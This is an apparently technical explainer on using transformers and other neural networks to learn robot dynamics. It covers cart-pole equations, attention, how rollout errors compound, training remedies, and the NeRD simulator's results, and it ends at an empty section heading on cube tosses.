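# Transformers as Models of Physical Systems: Can They Learn Dynamics Well Enough for Robot Control?

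## What does it mean for a transformer to model a physical system?

A dynamics model predicts a robot's state a moment from now, given its current state and a command to its motors. Engineers have long written such models as equations and solved them with an analytical simulator such as MuJoCo, which computes motion from the laws of mechanics. Since about 2020, researchers have also trained transformers, the neural networks behind language models, on recorded motion to make the same prediction. A controller can then plan with the trained network, or learn a skill from its predictions, without waiting for the simulator or wearing out the robot.

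### State, action and the one-step map

The state of a system is the list of numbers that describe it at one moment, and the action is the command that a controller applies for one time step. If s(t) is the state at step t and a(t) the action, the dynamics are a function f that gives the next state:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

For a robot arm, the state usually consists of joint positions and velocities, and the action consists of joint torques, as in *WestWorld* (2026), which trains a single model on many different robots.

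One example of a physical system is a cart that runs along a track with a pole hinged on top. The hinge has no motor, so the controller can only push the cart. In *Cart Pole*, from Gymnasium, a library of standard test problems for reinforcement learning, the state has four numbers: the cart's position x, its velocity, the pole's angle θ from upright, and the pole's angular velocity. The action is a push of fixed strength to the left or right.

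Here the function f is known. Tedrake (2009), in *The Acrobot and Cart-Pole*, a chapter of MIT course notes, derives the two accelerations for a pole whose mass sits at a single point. With θ counted from upright and positive when the pole leans right, they are:

x″ = [F + m sin θ (l θ′² − g cos θ)] / (M + m sin² θ)

θ″ = [(M + m) g sin θ − F cos θ − m l θ′² sin θ cos θ] / [l (M + m sin² θ)]

F is the push, M the mass of the cart, m the mass of the pole, l the distance from the hinge to that mass, g the acceleration of gravity, and each prime marks a rate of change. A version of Gymnasium's problem in the programming language Rust, on docs.rs, lists the constants: a 1 kg cart, a 0.1 kg pole with its centre of mass 0.5 m from the hinge, a push of 10 newtons and a time step of 0.02 seconds. Suppose the cart stands still with the pole upright, so that the state is (0, 0, 0, 0), and the controller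 pushes right. The formulas give the cart an acceleration of 10 m/s² and the pole one of −20 rad/s². Multiplying by 0.02 seconds and adding the result to the velocities yields the next state, (0, 0.2, 0, −0.4). The cart has begun to roll right and the pole to fall left. (Gymnasium spreads the pole's mass along a rod, so its own figures differ a little.)

A learned dynamics model replaces f with a network fitted to examples of states, actions and the states that followed. Training does not require the formulas above.

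### From a recorded trajectory to a prediction

The examples come from pushing the cart in varied ways and recording the four state values and the force every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds of motion give 500 rows of five numbers. A transformer for dynamics treats each row as a token, as a language model does with a word or piece of a word. A learned linear layer turns the row into a longer vector, typically a few hundred numbers, and another signal marks the row's position in the sequence.

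The network then mixes information between rows by attention. From each row's vector it computes three more vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update row n, it compares the query of row n with the key of every row i that it may use, and turns the comparisons into weights:

α(n,i) = exp(q(n)·k(i)/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q(n)·k(j)/√d)

Here d is the length of the key vectors. The weights are positive and add up to one, and the output for row n is the weighted sum of the values. Several such calculations, or heads, run side by side with different learned parameters. On the cart-pole, one head could average the pole's angle over the latest rows and another over slightly older ones. Later layers could then use the difference between the two averages to estimate how fast the pole is turning. Feedforward layers transform each row between rounds of attention.

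Attention in these models is causal. The output for a row depends only on that row and earlier ones, so the network cannot copy the future it has to predict. Attention also covers only a fixed number of recent rows, called the context window, which tends to be short in robot models. *FlashNeRD* (Ataei, Nabian and colleagues, 2026), a transformer simulator from NVIDIA, used ten steps in its accuracy tests. On the cart-pole, that would be a fifth of a second.

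A language model assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, but physical states vary continuously and have no such vocabulary. *Transformers for Modeling Physical Systems* (Geneva and Zabaras, 2020) therefore has the network output numbers directly and trains it on the squared distance between the predicted and true vectors. Many robot models predict the change in state and add it to the present state. In the worked example the true change is (0, 0.2, 0, −0.4). If the network outputs (0, 0.19, 0, −0.43), the mean squared error is (0.01² + 0.03²)/4, or 0.00025, and training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce this error over millions of examples. In practice the modeller first rescales each quantity, because otherwise the large changes in velocity would dominate the error. During training every input row comes from the recording, a practice called teacher forcing.

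### Why the model needs a past

The cart-pole formulas use only the present state, but a network can predict better when it also sees earlier states, even in a perfect simulation. In *Neural Robot Dynamics*, Xu, Heiden and colleagues (2025) trained networks to replace part of a robot simulator whose next state depends only on the current state and torques. Networks given a history still predicted better than one given only the current step, and a window of ten steps generally did better than a window of one or five. They suggest this is because velocities vary widely and a network with several past states can work out a smoothed velocity to use alongside the raw one, but they did not test that explanation separately.

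On real hardware, there is more reason to give the model past time steps, because the measured state leaves things out. For example, two carts may look alike, but the track of one drags on it with a force of 1 newton once it moves. If both carts are rolling right with the pole upright, a 10-newton push to the right adds 0.2 m/s to the free cart's speed in one step and 0.18 m/s to the other's. A network that receives only the current state and action can't tell the carts apart, so its best prediction under squared error is a value in between. A few earlier time steps, with their pushes and the resulting gains in speed, are enough to distinguish them. Past steps also help when a motor delivers its force one step late, because the force acting now is the one recorded at the previous step.

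In an early demonstration on legged robots, *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (Hwangbo and colleagues, 2019) trained a small network to predict the torque at a joint from past velocities and position errors (the gaps between commanded and actual position). Its predictions matched held-out measurements almost perfectly, and were far more accurate than those of an ideal motor model, which assumes instant response and no communication delay. For the wheels of a later robot, *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (2024) predicted motor current from past velocity readings, because friction, delay and backlash (the play between gears) are hard to capture with simple formulas.

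A history of past motion is also useful to networks that aren't transformers, including the two described here. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the walking controller RMA estimates terrain and payload from its last 50 pairs of states and actions, about half a second. *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics* (2026) compresses past motion and torques into four numbers and uses them to adjust mechanical equations as the robot's payload increases from 0.1 to 4 kg.

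Giving a transformer more history does not always improve its model of the system. *Track Any Motions under Any Disturbances* (2025) reports that a robot's interaction history contains so much noise and irrelevant information that it is hard to use directly. Xu and colleagues found that training occasionally broke down with windows longer than ten steps, such as twenty. However, Ataei and colleagues acknowledge that their short window may miss effects that depend on earlier history.

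### Rollouts

A single prediction covers 0.02 seconds of cart-pole motion, which is of little use to a controller. To predict further ahead, the program adds the predicted state and the next action to the window, drops the oldest row, and runs the model again. Repeating this produces a rollout, and the number of steps is its horizon. With a window of ten, by the eleventh prediction every state in the window is one the model predicted.

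A model's accuracy can be measured in two ways. One-step error is the error of a single prediction from true inputs, which the usual training minimises. Rollout error is the error when the model predicts many steps ahead from its own earlier predictions, and it is the error a controller faces. On a simulated cart-pole, Ataei and colleagues measured both over 2,048 test trajectories, in units of the typical spread of each quantity in the training data. The first prediction was off by about 0.00004 of that spread. Averaged over a 200-step rollout, the error was 0.06, more than a thousand times larger, though still small in absolute terms. The error compounds because each prediction starts from a slightly wrong state.

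### Origins in simulated physics

Geneva and Zabaras, at the University of Notre Dame, described their 2020 work as the first to apply transformers from language processing to surrogate modeling of physical systems. A surrogate is an approximate model that needs less computation than the solver it replaces. They used a scaled-down version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and their main addition was a new embedding, the step that turns a state into a vector. It draws on Koopman theory, which holds that even a nonlinear system evolves linearly when described by the right functions of its state, usually infinitely many. They trained an encoder to find a finite set of such functions, so that multiplying the vector by one fixed matrix would give the vector at the next step, and a decoder to turn vectors back into states. They then discarded the matrix and trained the transformer on the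 vectors.

The transformer was tested on three systems. The smallest was the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions diverge quickly from nearly identical starting points. The transformer was compared with an LSTM (a recurrent network that carries a running memory), a plain feedforward network, an echo-state network and a model that used only the Koopman matrix. The Koopman model was the most accurate over the first 64 steps, the length of the training window. Between steps 128 and 192, its relative squared error had risen to 2.03, compared with 0.022 for the transformer and 0.037 for the LSTM.

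The second system was fluid flowing past a cylinder, and the models had to predict the full pattern of velocity and pressure over 400 steps. The transformer's error in the velocity along the flow was 0.004, against 0.024 for a convolutional LSTM, a standard choice for such data. With an ordinary learned embedding, the same transformer's error rose to 0.029, and an LSTM with the Koopman embedding did about as badly. On the seven test flows, the low error therefore came from combining the transformer with the Koopman embedding. The third system was a chemical reaction spreading through three dimensions, and the only models compared on it were transformers of different depths.

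They also proved that one attention layer, with its input added back to its output, can approximate the explicit Adams methods, which advance a simulation by a weighted sum of past rates of change. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist but doesn't guarantee that training will find them. None of the three systems included actions, whereas a model for control has to predict the result of any action the controller might choose.

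### What a controller does with the model

Speed is the most obvious reason to want a surrogate. Simulators compute contact forces by iteration, and planning requires many predictions. In one experiment by Ataei and colleagues, a planner for the four-legged robot ANYmal considered 160 action sequences of 24 steps each, or 3,840 predictions per pass. Each decision took a median of 3.5 seconds with the analytical simulator MuJoCo Warp and 1.7 seconds with their learned model. The robot needs a new action every 0.02 seconds, so even the faster planner was far from real time. A network is not always faster than a simulator, since Ataei and colleagues report that the earlier Neural Robot Dynamics ran at about the speed of the simulator it imitated.

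A network can also capture effects that the equations miss. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (Schneider, Mahajan et al., 2026) studies an arm that air-filled artificial muscles move through tendons. The arm's friction changes with posture, and its response depends on what the muscles did before. The paper compares a physical model with 37 parameters to a network that receives past positions and commands, both fitted to the same data. On 800 recorded trajectories, the network was clearly more accurate after one 2-millisecond step and after 500 steps. It modelled only the muscles and tendons; a conventional simulator handled the rigid arm, which the equations describe well.

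A network is also differentiable, so one can compute how the pole's angle twenty steps from now would change if the current push were slightly stronger, and use that derivative to improve the push. Many simulators do not provide these derivatives.

One of the two main ways controllers use the model is model predictive control (MPC). The controller picks many candidate sequences of actions, uses the model to predict where each one leads, and scores the results. For the cart-pole, the score might penalise a leaning pole and a cart far from the centre. The controller applies the first action of the best sequence, measures the new state, and starts again. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) uses a transformer that predicts the next state from past states and actions, and searches for the sequence whose final predicted state is closest to a target.

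The alternative is to train a policy, a function that maps the robot's observations straight to an action. Reinforcement learning does this by trial and error, which can take place inside the learned model. In Gymnasium's cart-pole, the policy earns one point for every step until the pole tilts past 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre, for at most 500 steps. The trained policy needs no search, which makes it fast enough to run on a robot. But training it inside the model requires the model to stay accurate over more steps. An MPC planner can stop after a few dozen steps and start again from a new measurement, while a 500-step training episode may run to the end without one.

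## Why do small errors grow over a long prediction, and how can the growth be slowed?

At every step of a rollout, the model makes a new error, and the errors from earlier steps carry over. Whether those earlier errors shrink or grow depends mostly on the physical system.

### A bound on the error

Write s for the true state, ŝ for the predicted state and e(k) for the distance between them after k steps. Suppose the model f̂ errs by at most ε in one step. Suppose also that the true dynamics f, given the same action in two nearby states, stretch the distance between them by at most a factor L (the Lipschitz constant). Adding and subtracting f(ŝ, a) separates the new mistake from the inherited one:

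e(k+1) ≤ ‖f̂(ŝ, a) − f(ŝ, a)‖ + ‖f(ŝ, a) − f(s, a)‖ ≤ ε + L·e(k)

The rollout starts from the true state, so e(0) = 0. It follows that e(1) ≤ ε and e(2) ≤ ε + Lε, and after H steps

e(H) ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

If L is 1, the sum is Hε. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved the same bound for systems with random outcomes. They showed that L can be the stretch factor of the true system or the model, whichever is smaller, and that the bound is tight for deterministic linear models.

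Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε = 0.001 and multiplies the existing error by at most L. After H = 100 steps, the bound on the total error is about 0.02 for L = 0.95, 0.1 for L = 1 and 2.6 for L = 1.05. With L = 0.95, the bound stays near 0.02 however long the rollout runs, because old errors fade as fast as new ones arrive. If the modeller has scaled each quantity to have a typical spread of 1, an error of 2.6 would make the prediction useless.

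L also depends on what the robot is doing. According to Tedrake's formulas, when nothing pushes the cart, a pole falling from upright increases its tilt by about 10 percent every 0.02 seconds, so L is about 1.1. A pole hanging below the cart swings, and a small difference in its angle does not grow.

### Why real errors are usually smaller

The bound describes a worst case because it assumes that every mistake is as large as possible and points in the direction the system stretches most, and that the largest stretch factor applies everywhere. Real mistakes vary in size and sign, and partly cancel. Xu and colleagues used their transformer to simulate a cart-pole for 1,000 steps (16.67 seconds) with no force on the cart. The average error in the pole's angle was 0.0004 radians over 100 steps, 0.013 over 500 and 0.075 (under 5 degrees) over 1,000. The error grew faster than in proportion to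 the number of steps, but far more slowly than the bound would allow with a constant L of 1.05.

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, varied the stability of small linear systems and trained networks on each. In stable systems the error soon settled at a steady value. It grew quickly in systems near instability and became too large to plot in unstable ones. More noise in the system raised the error without making it diverge faster, and the depth and size of the network had little effect. In simulated robots the error often levelled off too, but mostly after the predictions had become useless for control.

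### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small differences grow on average, even though the motion stays within limits. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, behaves this way when it swings freely with enough energy. In *Chaos in a double pendulum*, Shinbrot, Grebogi and colleagues (1992) measured differences in a real one growing exponentially at a rate of 7.5 ± 1.5 per second, and a simulation gave 7.9. At a rate of 7.5, a difference becomes about 1,800 times larger every second.

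*Learning to Predict Chaos* (2025) gives a formula for how long a forecast stays usable in a system whose differences grow at rate λ:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(η/ε)

Here η is the largest error the user can accept. If η is a thousand times ε, a forecast of this pendulum lasts about 0.9 seconds, and a model ten times as accurate adds only 0.3 seconds. An analytical simulator that starts from a slightly wrong measurement has the same limit, so better training can't remove it. The formula is a simplification, because a single rate describes the loss of information only while one knows the state very precisely (Murphy and Bassett, 2022, *Characterizing information loss in a chaotic double pendulum with the Information Bottleneck*).

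Short predictions can still be accurate. Over 100 steps of free double-pendulum motion, Xu and colleagues' transformer had mean joint errors of 0.004 and 0.007 radians.

### Teacher forcing and its blind spot

In the derivation, ε is the model's error at the states the rollout visits, which after the first step are the model's own predictions. Teacher forcing trains the network only on true histories, so it doesn't directly reduce this error. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) uses the other form of the bound, in which ε has to cover the error only at true states, but L measures the model's sensitivity to small input errors instead of the true system's. Training on true histories doesn't limit that sensitivity, so the problem remains.

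For example, in every recorded cart-pole window, the change in the pole's angle between rows agrees with its angular velocity. The network can therefore fit the training data by taking the speed from either the velocity column or the differences between angles. In a rollout, the predicted angles and velocities disagree slightly. A network that relies on the angles then turns an error of 0.001 radians into an error of 0.05 radians per second in the speed, which makes its next prediction worse.

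*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) compares teacher forcing with training a model on its own rollouts, using recordings of the ANYmal robot. Singh rebuilt the recurrent network of the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator for training policies, and trained it both ways on ten 20-second episodes, holding out each episode once. At 368 steps, or about seven seconds, teacher forcing gave 5.9 times the error of rollout training and did worse on all ten episodes. At a single step it was slightly better, as expected, since it trains for single-step prediction.

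Singh also trained a transformer with both teacher forcing and rollout training. The teacher-forced version diverged. The rollout-trained version had an error of 2.0 at 368 steps, worse than the 0.94 from always guessing the average state. This is weak evidence against transformers, since Singh did not tune them and tested them on only four trajectories. When Singh matched the transformer's size to the recurrent network's, the test did not show a clear difference between the two.

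Teacher forcing doesn't always fail, however. Xu and colleagues used it for the transformer that simulated 1,000 steps of the cart-pole, and Ataei and colleagues train theirs on single-step changes. The difference may come from the training data. For each robot, Xu and colleagues generated 100,000 trajectories of 100 steps with random starting states and random torques, whereas Singh had 10,000 rows of one gait. Such broad data probably includes correct examples near most of the states that the model's mistakes lead to, though neither study tested this explanation. Real robots rarely provide such data, partly because random commands can damage them.

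### Making each step more accurate

The simplest remedy is to predict the change in state instead of the state itself. Suppose the pole leans by 0.1 radians and turns at 0.2 radians per second, so that it moves 0.004 radians in one step. A 1 percent error in the predicted angle is about 0.001 radians, a quarter of the movement, while a 1 percent error in the predicted change is only 0.00004 radians. On the double pendulum, Xu and colleagues found that predicting the full state gave 26 times the error of predicting the change.

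Lambert and colleagues found that predicting the change in state was not consistently better than predicting the next state directly on a simulated cart-pole, arm and quadrotor. Predicting the change is harder at very short time steps, because the change shrinks while the sensor noise stays the same. That may be why, on a real 27-gram quadrotor, their models predicted better from data recorded at a lower frequency.

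The usual normalisation of the outputs subtracts the mean of each change in the training data and divides by the standard deviation. Accuracy fell when Xu and colleagues left this out. Lambert and colleagues saw little effect on their linear systems, perhaps because the state values were already of similar size. Normalisation adds almost no computation, but it ties the scale to the training data. If the robot later moves much faster than in the recordings, the network has to work with values outside the range it learned.

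Asadi and colleagues instead reduced the model's L by limiting how sharply the network can respond to its input, and reported benefits in their experiments. If the limit is too strict, however, the network cannot represent a falling pole, which requires it to increase differences by 10 percent per step.

### Preparing the model for its own mistakes

Another approach is to damage the training histories on purpose. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, add random noise to every past state but keep the true next state as the target:

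loss = Σᵢ ‖s(i+1) − f̂(s(i) + σξ(i), …, s(0) + σξ(0))‖²

Each ξ is a random draw from a normal distribution, and σ sets the size of the noise. The network learns to return to the true path from a slightly wrong history. If it predicts the change in state, the target has to be the true next state minus the noisy current state, or the network will learn to carry the error into the next step.

The noise level needs tuning. On the simulated planetary orbits that Liu and colleagues used, σ = 0.1 worked best, while less noise let errors build up and more noise obscured the signal. Random noise differs from a model's real mistakes, which tend to go in the same direction for many steps. A network that treats unfamiliar states as noise may also pull a real but unusual state back towards ordinary ones. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes a refinement called Diffusion Forcing, which gives each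 item in the sequence its own noise level and keeps rollouts stable well beyond the training length.

The most direct remedy is to train on the rollout itself. The model predicts N steps, receives its own outputs as inputs, and pays for the error at each step:

loss = Σᵢ₌₁ᴺ ‖ŝ(t+i) − s(t+i)‖²

Training a transformer on its own outputs is slower than teacher forcing, because the model has to run once for each step, in order, instead of learning from all rows of a window in parallel. To learn how an early prediction affected a late error, training also has to multiply the derivatives of all the steps between them, and this product can grow by the same factor L per step as the errors do. With L = 1.05, it can grow 131-fold over 100 steps.

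List, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off in simulators of fluids and similar systems in *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics*. They note that earlier work found that longer training rollouts bring diminishing returns and sometimes do harm. In their own tests, the most accurate method ran the model on its own outputs during training and passed derivatives back through the steps. Running the model on its own outputs without passing derivatives between steps took less computation and was almost as accurate.

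Training over several steps doesn't always improve predictions, even in theory. In *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed linear systems. When the model sees the full state, one-step training gives the lowest prediction error as the amount of data grows, and often better control as well. When sensors miss part of the state and the model doesn't account for this, fitting a separate predictor for each future step can greatly reduce the error. Real robots are closer to the second case, though they are not linear.

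*SkyJEPA* (2026) instead runs the rollout in a compressed state that the network learns. On quadrotors, its errors grew more slowly than those of a model that predicted the physical state directly.

### A robot arm predicted for two and a half minutes

In *Learning-Based Dynamics Modeling and Robust Control for Tendon-Driven Continuum Robots*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested several of these remedies together on a robot arm 0.768 metres tall that bends along its whole length. Nine motors pull on tendons inside the arm. The tendons stretch and rub, so the same command can lead to different positions depending on what the arm did before.

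Zou and colleagues trained a GRU, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer, to predict changes in motor angles, motor speeds and the position and orientation of the tip. They recorded about 5.1 hours of motion at 50 steps per second, on six days. In training, the network processed 50 measured steps to fill its memory, then predicted the next 50 from its own outputs. They propagated derivatives back through both the memory and the predicted measurements.

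On test data, the network's first predicted tip position was off by 1.43 mm. When the network did not predict the change in state, this first error was above 20 mm. In the hardest test, the network received motor commands but no measurements for 2.5 minutes, or 7,500 steps. Its mean error was 24.6 mm, about 3 percent of the arm's height. If an error of 1.43 mm had been added at every step, the total would have passed 10 metres. The arm probably helps, because its elastic body tends to settle into a shape that the tendons determine, so many errors fade.

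The teacher-forced version began about as accurately as the others and then diverged rapidly. Another version received its own predictions during training but passed no derivatives back through them. Its errors grew more slowly than the teacher-forced version's, but it missed detail at the extremes of the motion. This fits List and colleagues' finding that this kind of rollout training, which takes less compute, gives much of the benefit.

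Training on more varied data also reduced the error. A model trained on two days of recordings had a first-step error of 3.67 mm on a new day, while one trained on about the same amount of data, sampled from five days, had an error of 1.57 mm.

Zou and colleagues then trained a control policy through the model, using 250-step rollouts, five times longer than those used to train the model. On the real arm, at the slowest speed, the policy tracked position about as well as the best conventional controller (25.3 mm error against 24.5 mm) and orientation much better (7.2° against 23.1°). At 2.5 times that speed, its position error was also lower (36.1 mm against 43.6 mm). These results show that rollout training can work on real hardware, but they come from a recurrent network on one arm.

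### How far ahead a controller needs to see

The accuracy a controller needs depends on how long it goes without a new measurement. An MPC planner gets one at every step, so its rollouts start with almost no error and can be short. Lambert and colleagues note that most such planners look 20 to 30 steps ahead. With ε = 0.001 and L = 1.05, the error bound is 0.05 after 25 steps and 2.6 after 100. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also lists returning regularly to observed evidence as one remedy for compounding errors.

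A planner also only needs to rank its options correctly. If the model misjudges every sequence of actions by the same amount, the best one still ranks first. But one badly predicted sequence can be enough to make the planner choose wrongly, so *ATLAS* (2026) applies the bound to the worst of all the candidates. A planner with a short horizon of half a second also cannot account for anything that happens later.

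A policy that trains inside the model gets no such correction during an episode, and every reward depends on a predicted state. Episodes can last 1,000 steps in the ANYmal tasks of Xu and colleagues. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) shows that a one-step model's error in the predicted total reward over H steps can grow with H(H − 1)/2. Suppose the state error grows by 0.001 per step, and each unit of state error shifts the reward by at most one point. The predicted total is then off by at most 0.3 points over 25 steps, but it can be off by 125 over the 500 steps of a full cart-pole episode, a quarter of the highest possible score.

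In practice, the policy's own reactions reduce this error growth. A policy that pushes the predicted pole back towards upright shrinks the differences that would otherwise grow, but only after it has learned to balance, so this doesn't help early in training. A common compromise is to start many short rollouts from recorded states instead of simulating whole episodes, which *World Models* credits with preventing the long build-up of error. Because the policy then never experiences a full episode, a second network has to estimate the reward beyond the end of each rollout, and its mistakes also affect what the policy learns.

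## How does a transformer take over the physics solver of a robot simulator?

A policy that trains inside a learned model for full episodes needs predictions that stay usable for hundreds of steps. Xu and colleagues built Neural Robot Dynamics (NeRD) to make such predictions. It is the transformer whose cart-pole angle was off by less than 5 degrees on average over 1,000 steps. Each NeRD network is specific to one robot and replaces only the part of the simulator that works out how forces change that robot's motion.

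### The stages of a simulation step

Take the four-legged robot ANYmal, walking under a policy that outputs a target position for each joint. A conventional simulator goes through four stages in every time step:

1. Collision detection compares the shapes of the robot and its surroundings and finds where they touch or nearly touch.
2. The low-level controller turns the policy's action into joint torques. If a knee is 0.1 radians short of its target and the controller's stiffness is 50 newton-metres per radian, the motor applies 5 newton-metres, less some damping.
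3. The dynamics and contact solvers compute the acceleration of every joint and of the body.
4. Time integration turns the accelerations into new velocities and positions.

Most of the difficulty lies in stage 3. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the simulator's documentation, gives the equation of motion as

M v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀ f

Here v̇ is the acceleration, M the robot's inertia, c the effect of gravity and rotation, and τ the torques from stage 2. The forces at the contacts and other constraints are f, and Jᵀ converts them into torques at the joints. The robot's posture and speed determine M, c and J. The forces f are harder to find, because the force of the ground on one foot depends on the torques and on the forces at the other feet. With rigid surfaces and friction, solving for f exactly can be very slow in the worst case, so simulators approximate it. MuJoCo simplifies the problem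 by treating surfaces as slightly soft, then improves its answer in repeated sweeps over the contacts. About ten sweeps are enough for typical robots.

Simulators often divide each time step into smaller substeps to keep the simulation stable. Xu and colleagues used 16 substeps for Ant, a simulated four-legged test robot.

NeRD replaces stages 3 and 4 with one pass through a transformer, which predicts the change in state across all the substeps. Collision detection and the low-level controller stay analytical. Xu and colleagues split the simulator here because the quantities that enter stage 3 have the same meaning in every task. A network that maps states and actions straight to the next state has to learn the floor and the controller from its training data. If someone raises the floor by 10 cm, that network cannot detect the change. With NeRD, collision detection finds the new floor and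 passes its position to the transformer.

### What the network receives

The network's input for one time step is the robot's state, the contacts, the joint torques and the direction of gravity. The state consists of the position, orientation and velocity of the robot's base (the main body of a walking robot) and the angles and velocities of its joints.

Xu and colleagues describe contacts using a fixed set of points on the robot, chosen in advance. For each point, collision detection supplies the point's position, the matching point on the other surface, the direction perpendicular to that surface, and the distance between the two points, which is zero or negative when they touch. If the distance exceeds a threshold of at least 10 cm, the program sets all these entries to zero. The threshold has to leave a margin because a foot that starts the time step above the ground may hit it before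 the time step ends. At 3 metres per second, a foot falls 5 cm in a sixtieth of a second. The input contains no contact forces, so the network has to learn their effect from the training data.

All of this is expressed in the robot's base frame, a set of axes that moves and turns with the body. A robot that stands ten metres further along, or faces north instead of east, moves in the same way as long as its contacts are the same relative to its body. In the base frame, the inputs are also the same, because the base's position is always zero and its orientation never changes.

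Tilting the robot, however, changes the direction of gravity relative to its body, so NeRD receives gravity as a unit vector in the base frame. With axes that point forward, left and up, this vector is (0, 0, −1) for a level robot and (0.5, 0, −0.87) for one whose nose points 30 degrees down.

Each of the ten time steps in the history uses the robot's base frame at that step. The transformer predicts the change in state, measured in the current step's frame. If it used the next step's frame, the predicted movement would always be zero, because a robot is always at position zero in its own frame. The program then converts the predicted state back into world coordinates.

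### Network and training data

Training minimises the squared error of the predicted change, averaged over N examples and the S numbers in the state:

loss = (1/NS) Σ ‖f̂({s(k), C(k), τ(k), g(k)} for k = t−9, …, t) − Δs(t+1)‖²

C stands for the contact quantities, g for the gravity vector and Δs for the true change in state. Xu and colleagues normalise the inputs and outputs and use teacher forcing.

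The network is a lightweight version of GPT-2. It represents each step as a vector of 192 numbers for simpler systems and 384 for the others. The vectors pass through six layers of causal attention with twelve heads, and then a small network outputs the change in state. Apart from the vector size, Xu and colleagues used the same settings for all six of their systems: a cart-pole, a double pendulum, Ant, ANYmal, the seven-joint Franka arm and a tossed cube. The NeRD model that Ataei and colleagues later trained for ANYmal had 9.8 million parameters.

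The 100,000 random trajectories for each robot came from Warp, NVIDIA's GPU simulation software, with a solver based on Featherstone's algorithms for jointed bodies. The cart-pole was simulated at 60 steps per second, so its trajectories add up to about 46 hours of motion. The torques stayed within the motors' limits, and for some systems the position of the ground was also random. No trajectory came from a walking or reaching policy, so the same model could later be used for several tasks.

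### Accuracy on passive motion

Xu and colleagues first tested the models on robots with no motor torque, starting each robot from 2,048 random states. They compared NeRD's rollouts with Warp's and averaged the error over the whole rollout, so the error at the end is typically larger than the reported figure.

On a cart-pole with a pole one metre long, the mean error in the cart's position was 0.2 mm over 100 steps, 4 mm over 500 and 33 mm over 1,000. This test involves no contact.

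Ant has eight joints and a body that can move freely, and it collides with the ground. Over 500 steps, the mean error for the 1.2-metre-wide robot was 5.7 cm in body position, 0.095 radians (about 5 degrees) in body orientation and 0.077 radians in the joint angles. However, an unpowered Ant usually comes to rest within that time, and errors can't grow much once it lies still, so walking is harder to predict.

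For the double pendulum, one model had to handle seven set-ups, one with the ground out of reach and six with the ground at different heights and angles. When the pendulum swung freely, the mean errors over 100 steps were 0.004 radians for the first joint and 0.007 for the second. In five of the ground set-ups, the mean joint errors ranged from 0.005 to 0.018 radians. In the worst, they reached 0.029 and 0.056 radians, so contact made the second joint's error up to eight times larger, though still only 3.2 degrees.

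Long rollouts were less accurate on some robots. Ataei and colleagues trained a speed-optimised NeRD on the Franka arm, and its error averaged 0.006 of each quantity's typical spread in 15-step rollouts but 0.75 in 200-step rollouts.

### Policies trained only inside the model

The random training motion contains nothing like a steady walk, so a policy that learns to walk reaches states unlike those in the model's training data. To test the model under these conditions, Xu and colleagues trained three policies for each of seven tasks entirely inside NeRD, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They then ran every policy for 2,048 episodes in NeRD and again in Warp, without further training.

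| Task | Mean reward in Warp | Mean reward in NeRD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: swing the pole up | 1212.5 | 1212.6 | +0.01% |
| Franka: reach a target | 89.3 | 91.1 | +2.02% |
| Ant: run | 2541.5 | 2649.5 | +4.25% |
| Ant: spin as fast as possible | 2624.7 | 3076.2 | +17.21% |
| Ant: spin at 5 radians per second | 1630.2 | 1670.5 | +2.47% |
| ANYmal: walk forward | 1323.4 | 1323.1 | −0.02% |
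| ANYmal: walk sideways | 1360.2 | 1359.2 | −0.07% |

The ANYmal results are the most impressive because those episodes last up to 1,000 steps and take the robot far outside the area covered by the training data. The reward is at most 1.5 points per step, so a total of 1,323 is about 88 percent of the maximum. The policies therefore walked well in Warp, and NeRD predicted their reward almost exactly.

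Ant's fast spin has the largest gap. Its reward in each step is the spinning speed plus a term for staying upright. The reward has no upper limit, so a policy earns more by pushing the robot to extreme speeds. NeRD overestimated the rewards the policies would earn on this task. When the task was to hold a speed of 5 radians per second, the gap was only 2.5 percent. This suggests the model's errors grow at extreme speeds, although the rewards in the fast spin also varied a lot between episodes, with a standard deviation of 641 in Warp.

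The same NeRD model also worked with different low-level controllers. The Franka policy in the table outputs changes in joint position. When Xu and colleagues repeated the task with a policy that outputs torques, the gap was 0.11 percent. The network receives torques in either case, so its training data does not need to include the controller.

The table compares the same policies in two simulators, so it does not show whether policies trained in Warp would have done better. Ataei and colleagues made that comparison for ANYmal, testing one policy per method in the analytical simulator. The policy trained in NeRD earned a reward of 27.0, and the policy trained in the analytical simulator earned 27.8.

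### A real arm

Xu and colleagues also ran a reaching policy trained in NeRD zero-shot on a real Franka arm, which had to move its hand to 50 targets. The settled hand was on average 1.9 mm from the target (standard deviation 0.7 mm), compared with 4.6 mm (standard deviation 2.7 mm) for a policy trained in Warp.

NeRD's lead of a few millimetres could come from variation between reinforcement learning runs, which often produce somewhat different policies. NeRD is unlikely to have won by modelling the arm better, because it learned the arm's dynamics from Warp and so had no information about the real arm that Warp lacked.

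Reaching also tolerates an inaccurate model, because the arm touches nothing and the policy can correct its movement using the hand's current position, which it receives at every step. The experiment shows that a policy trained only in NeRD can work on a real robot, but it gives little evidence of how accurate the model is.

### Real cube tosses

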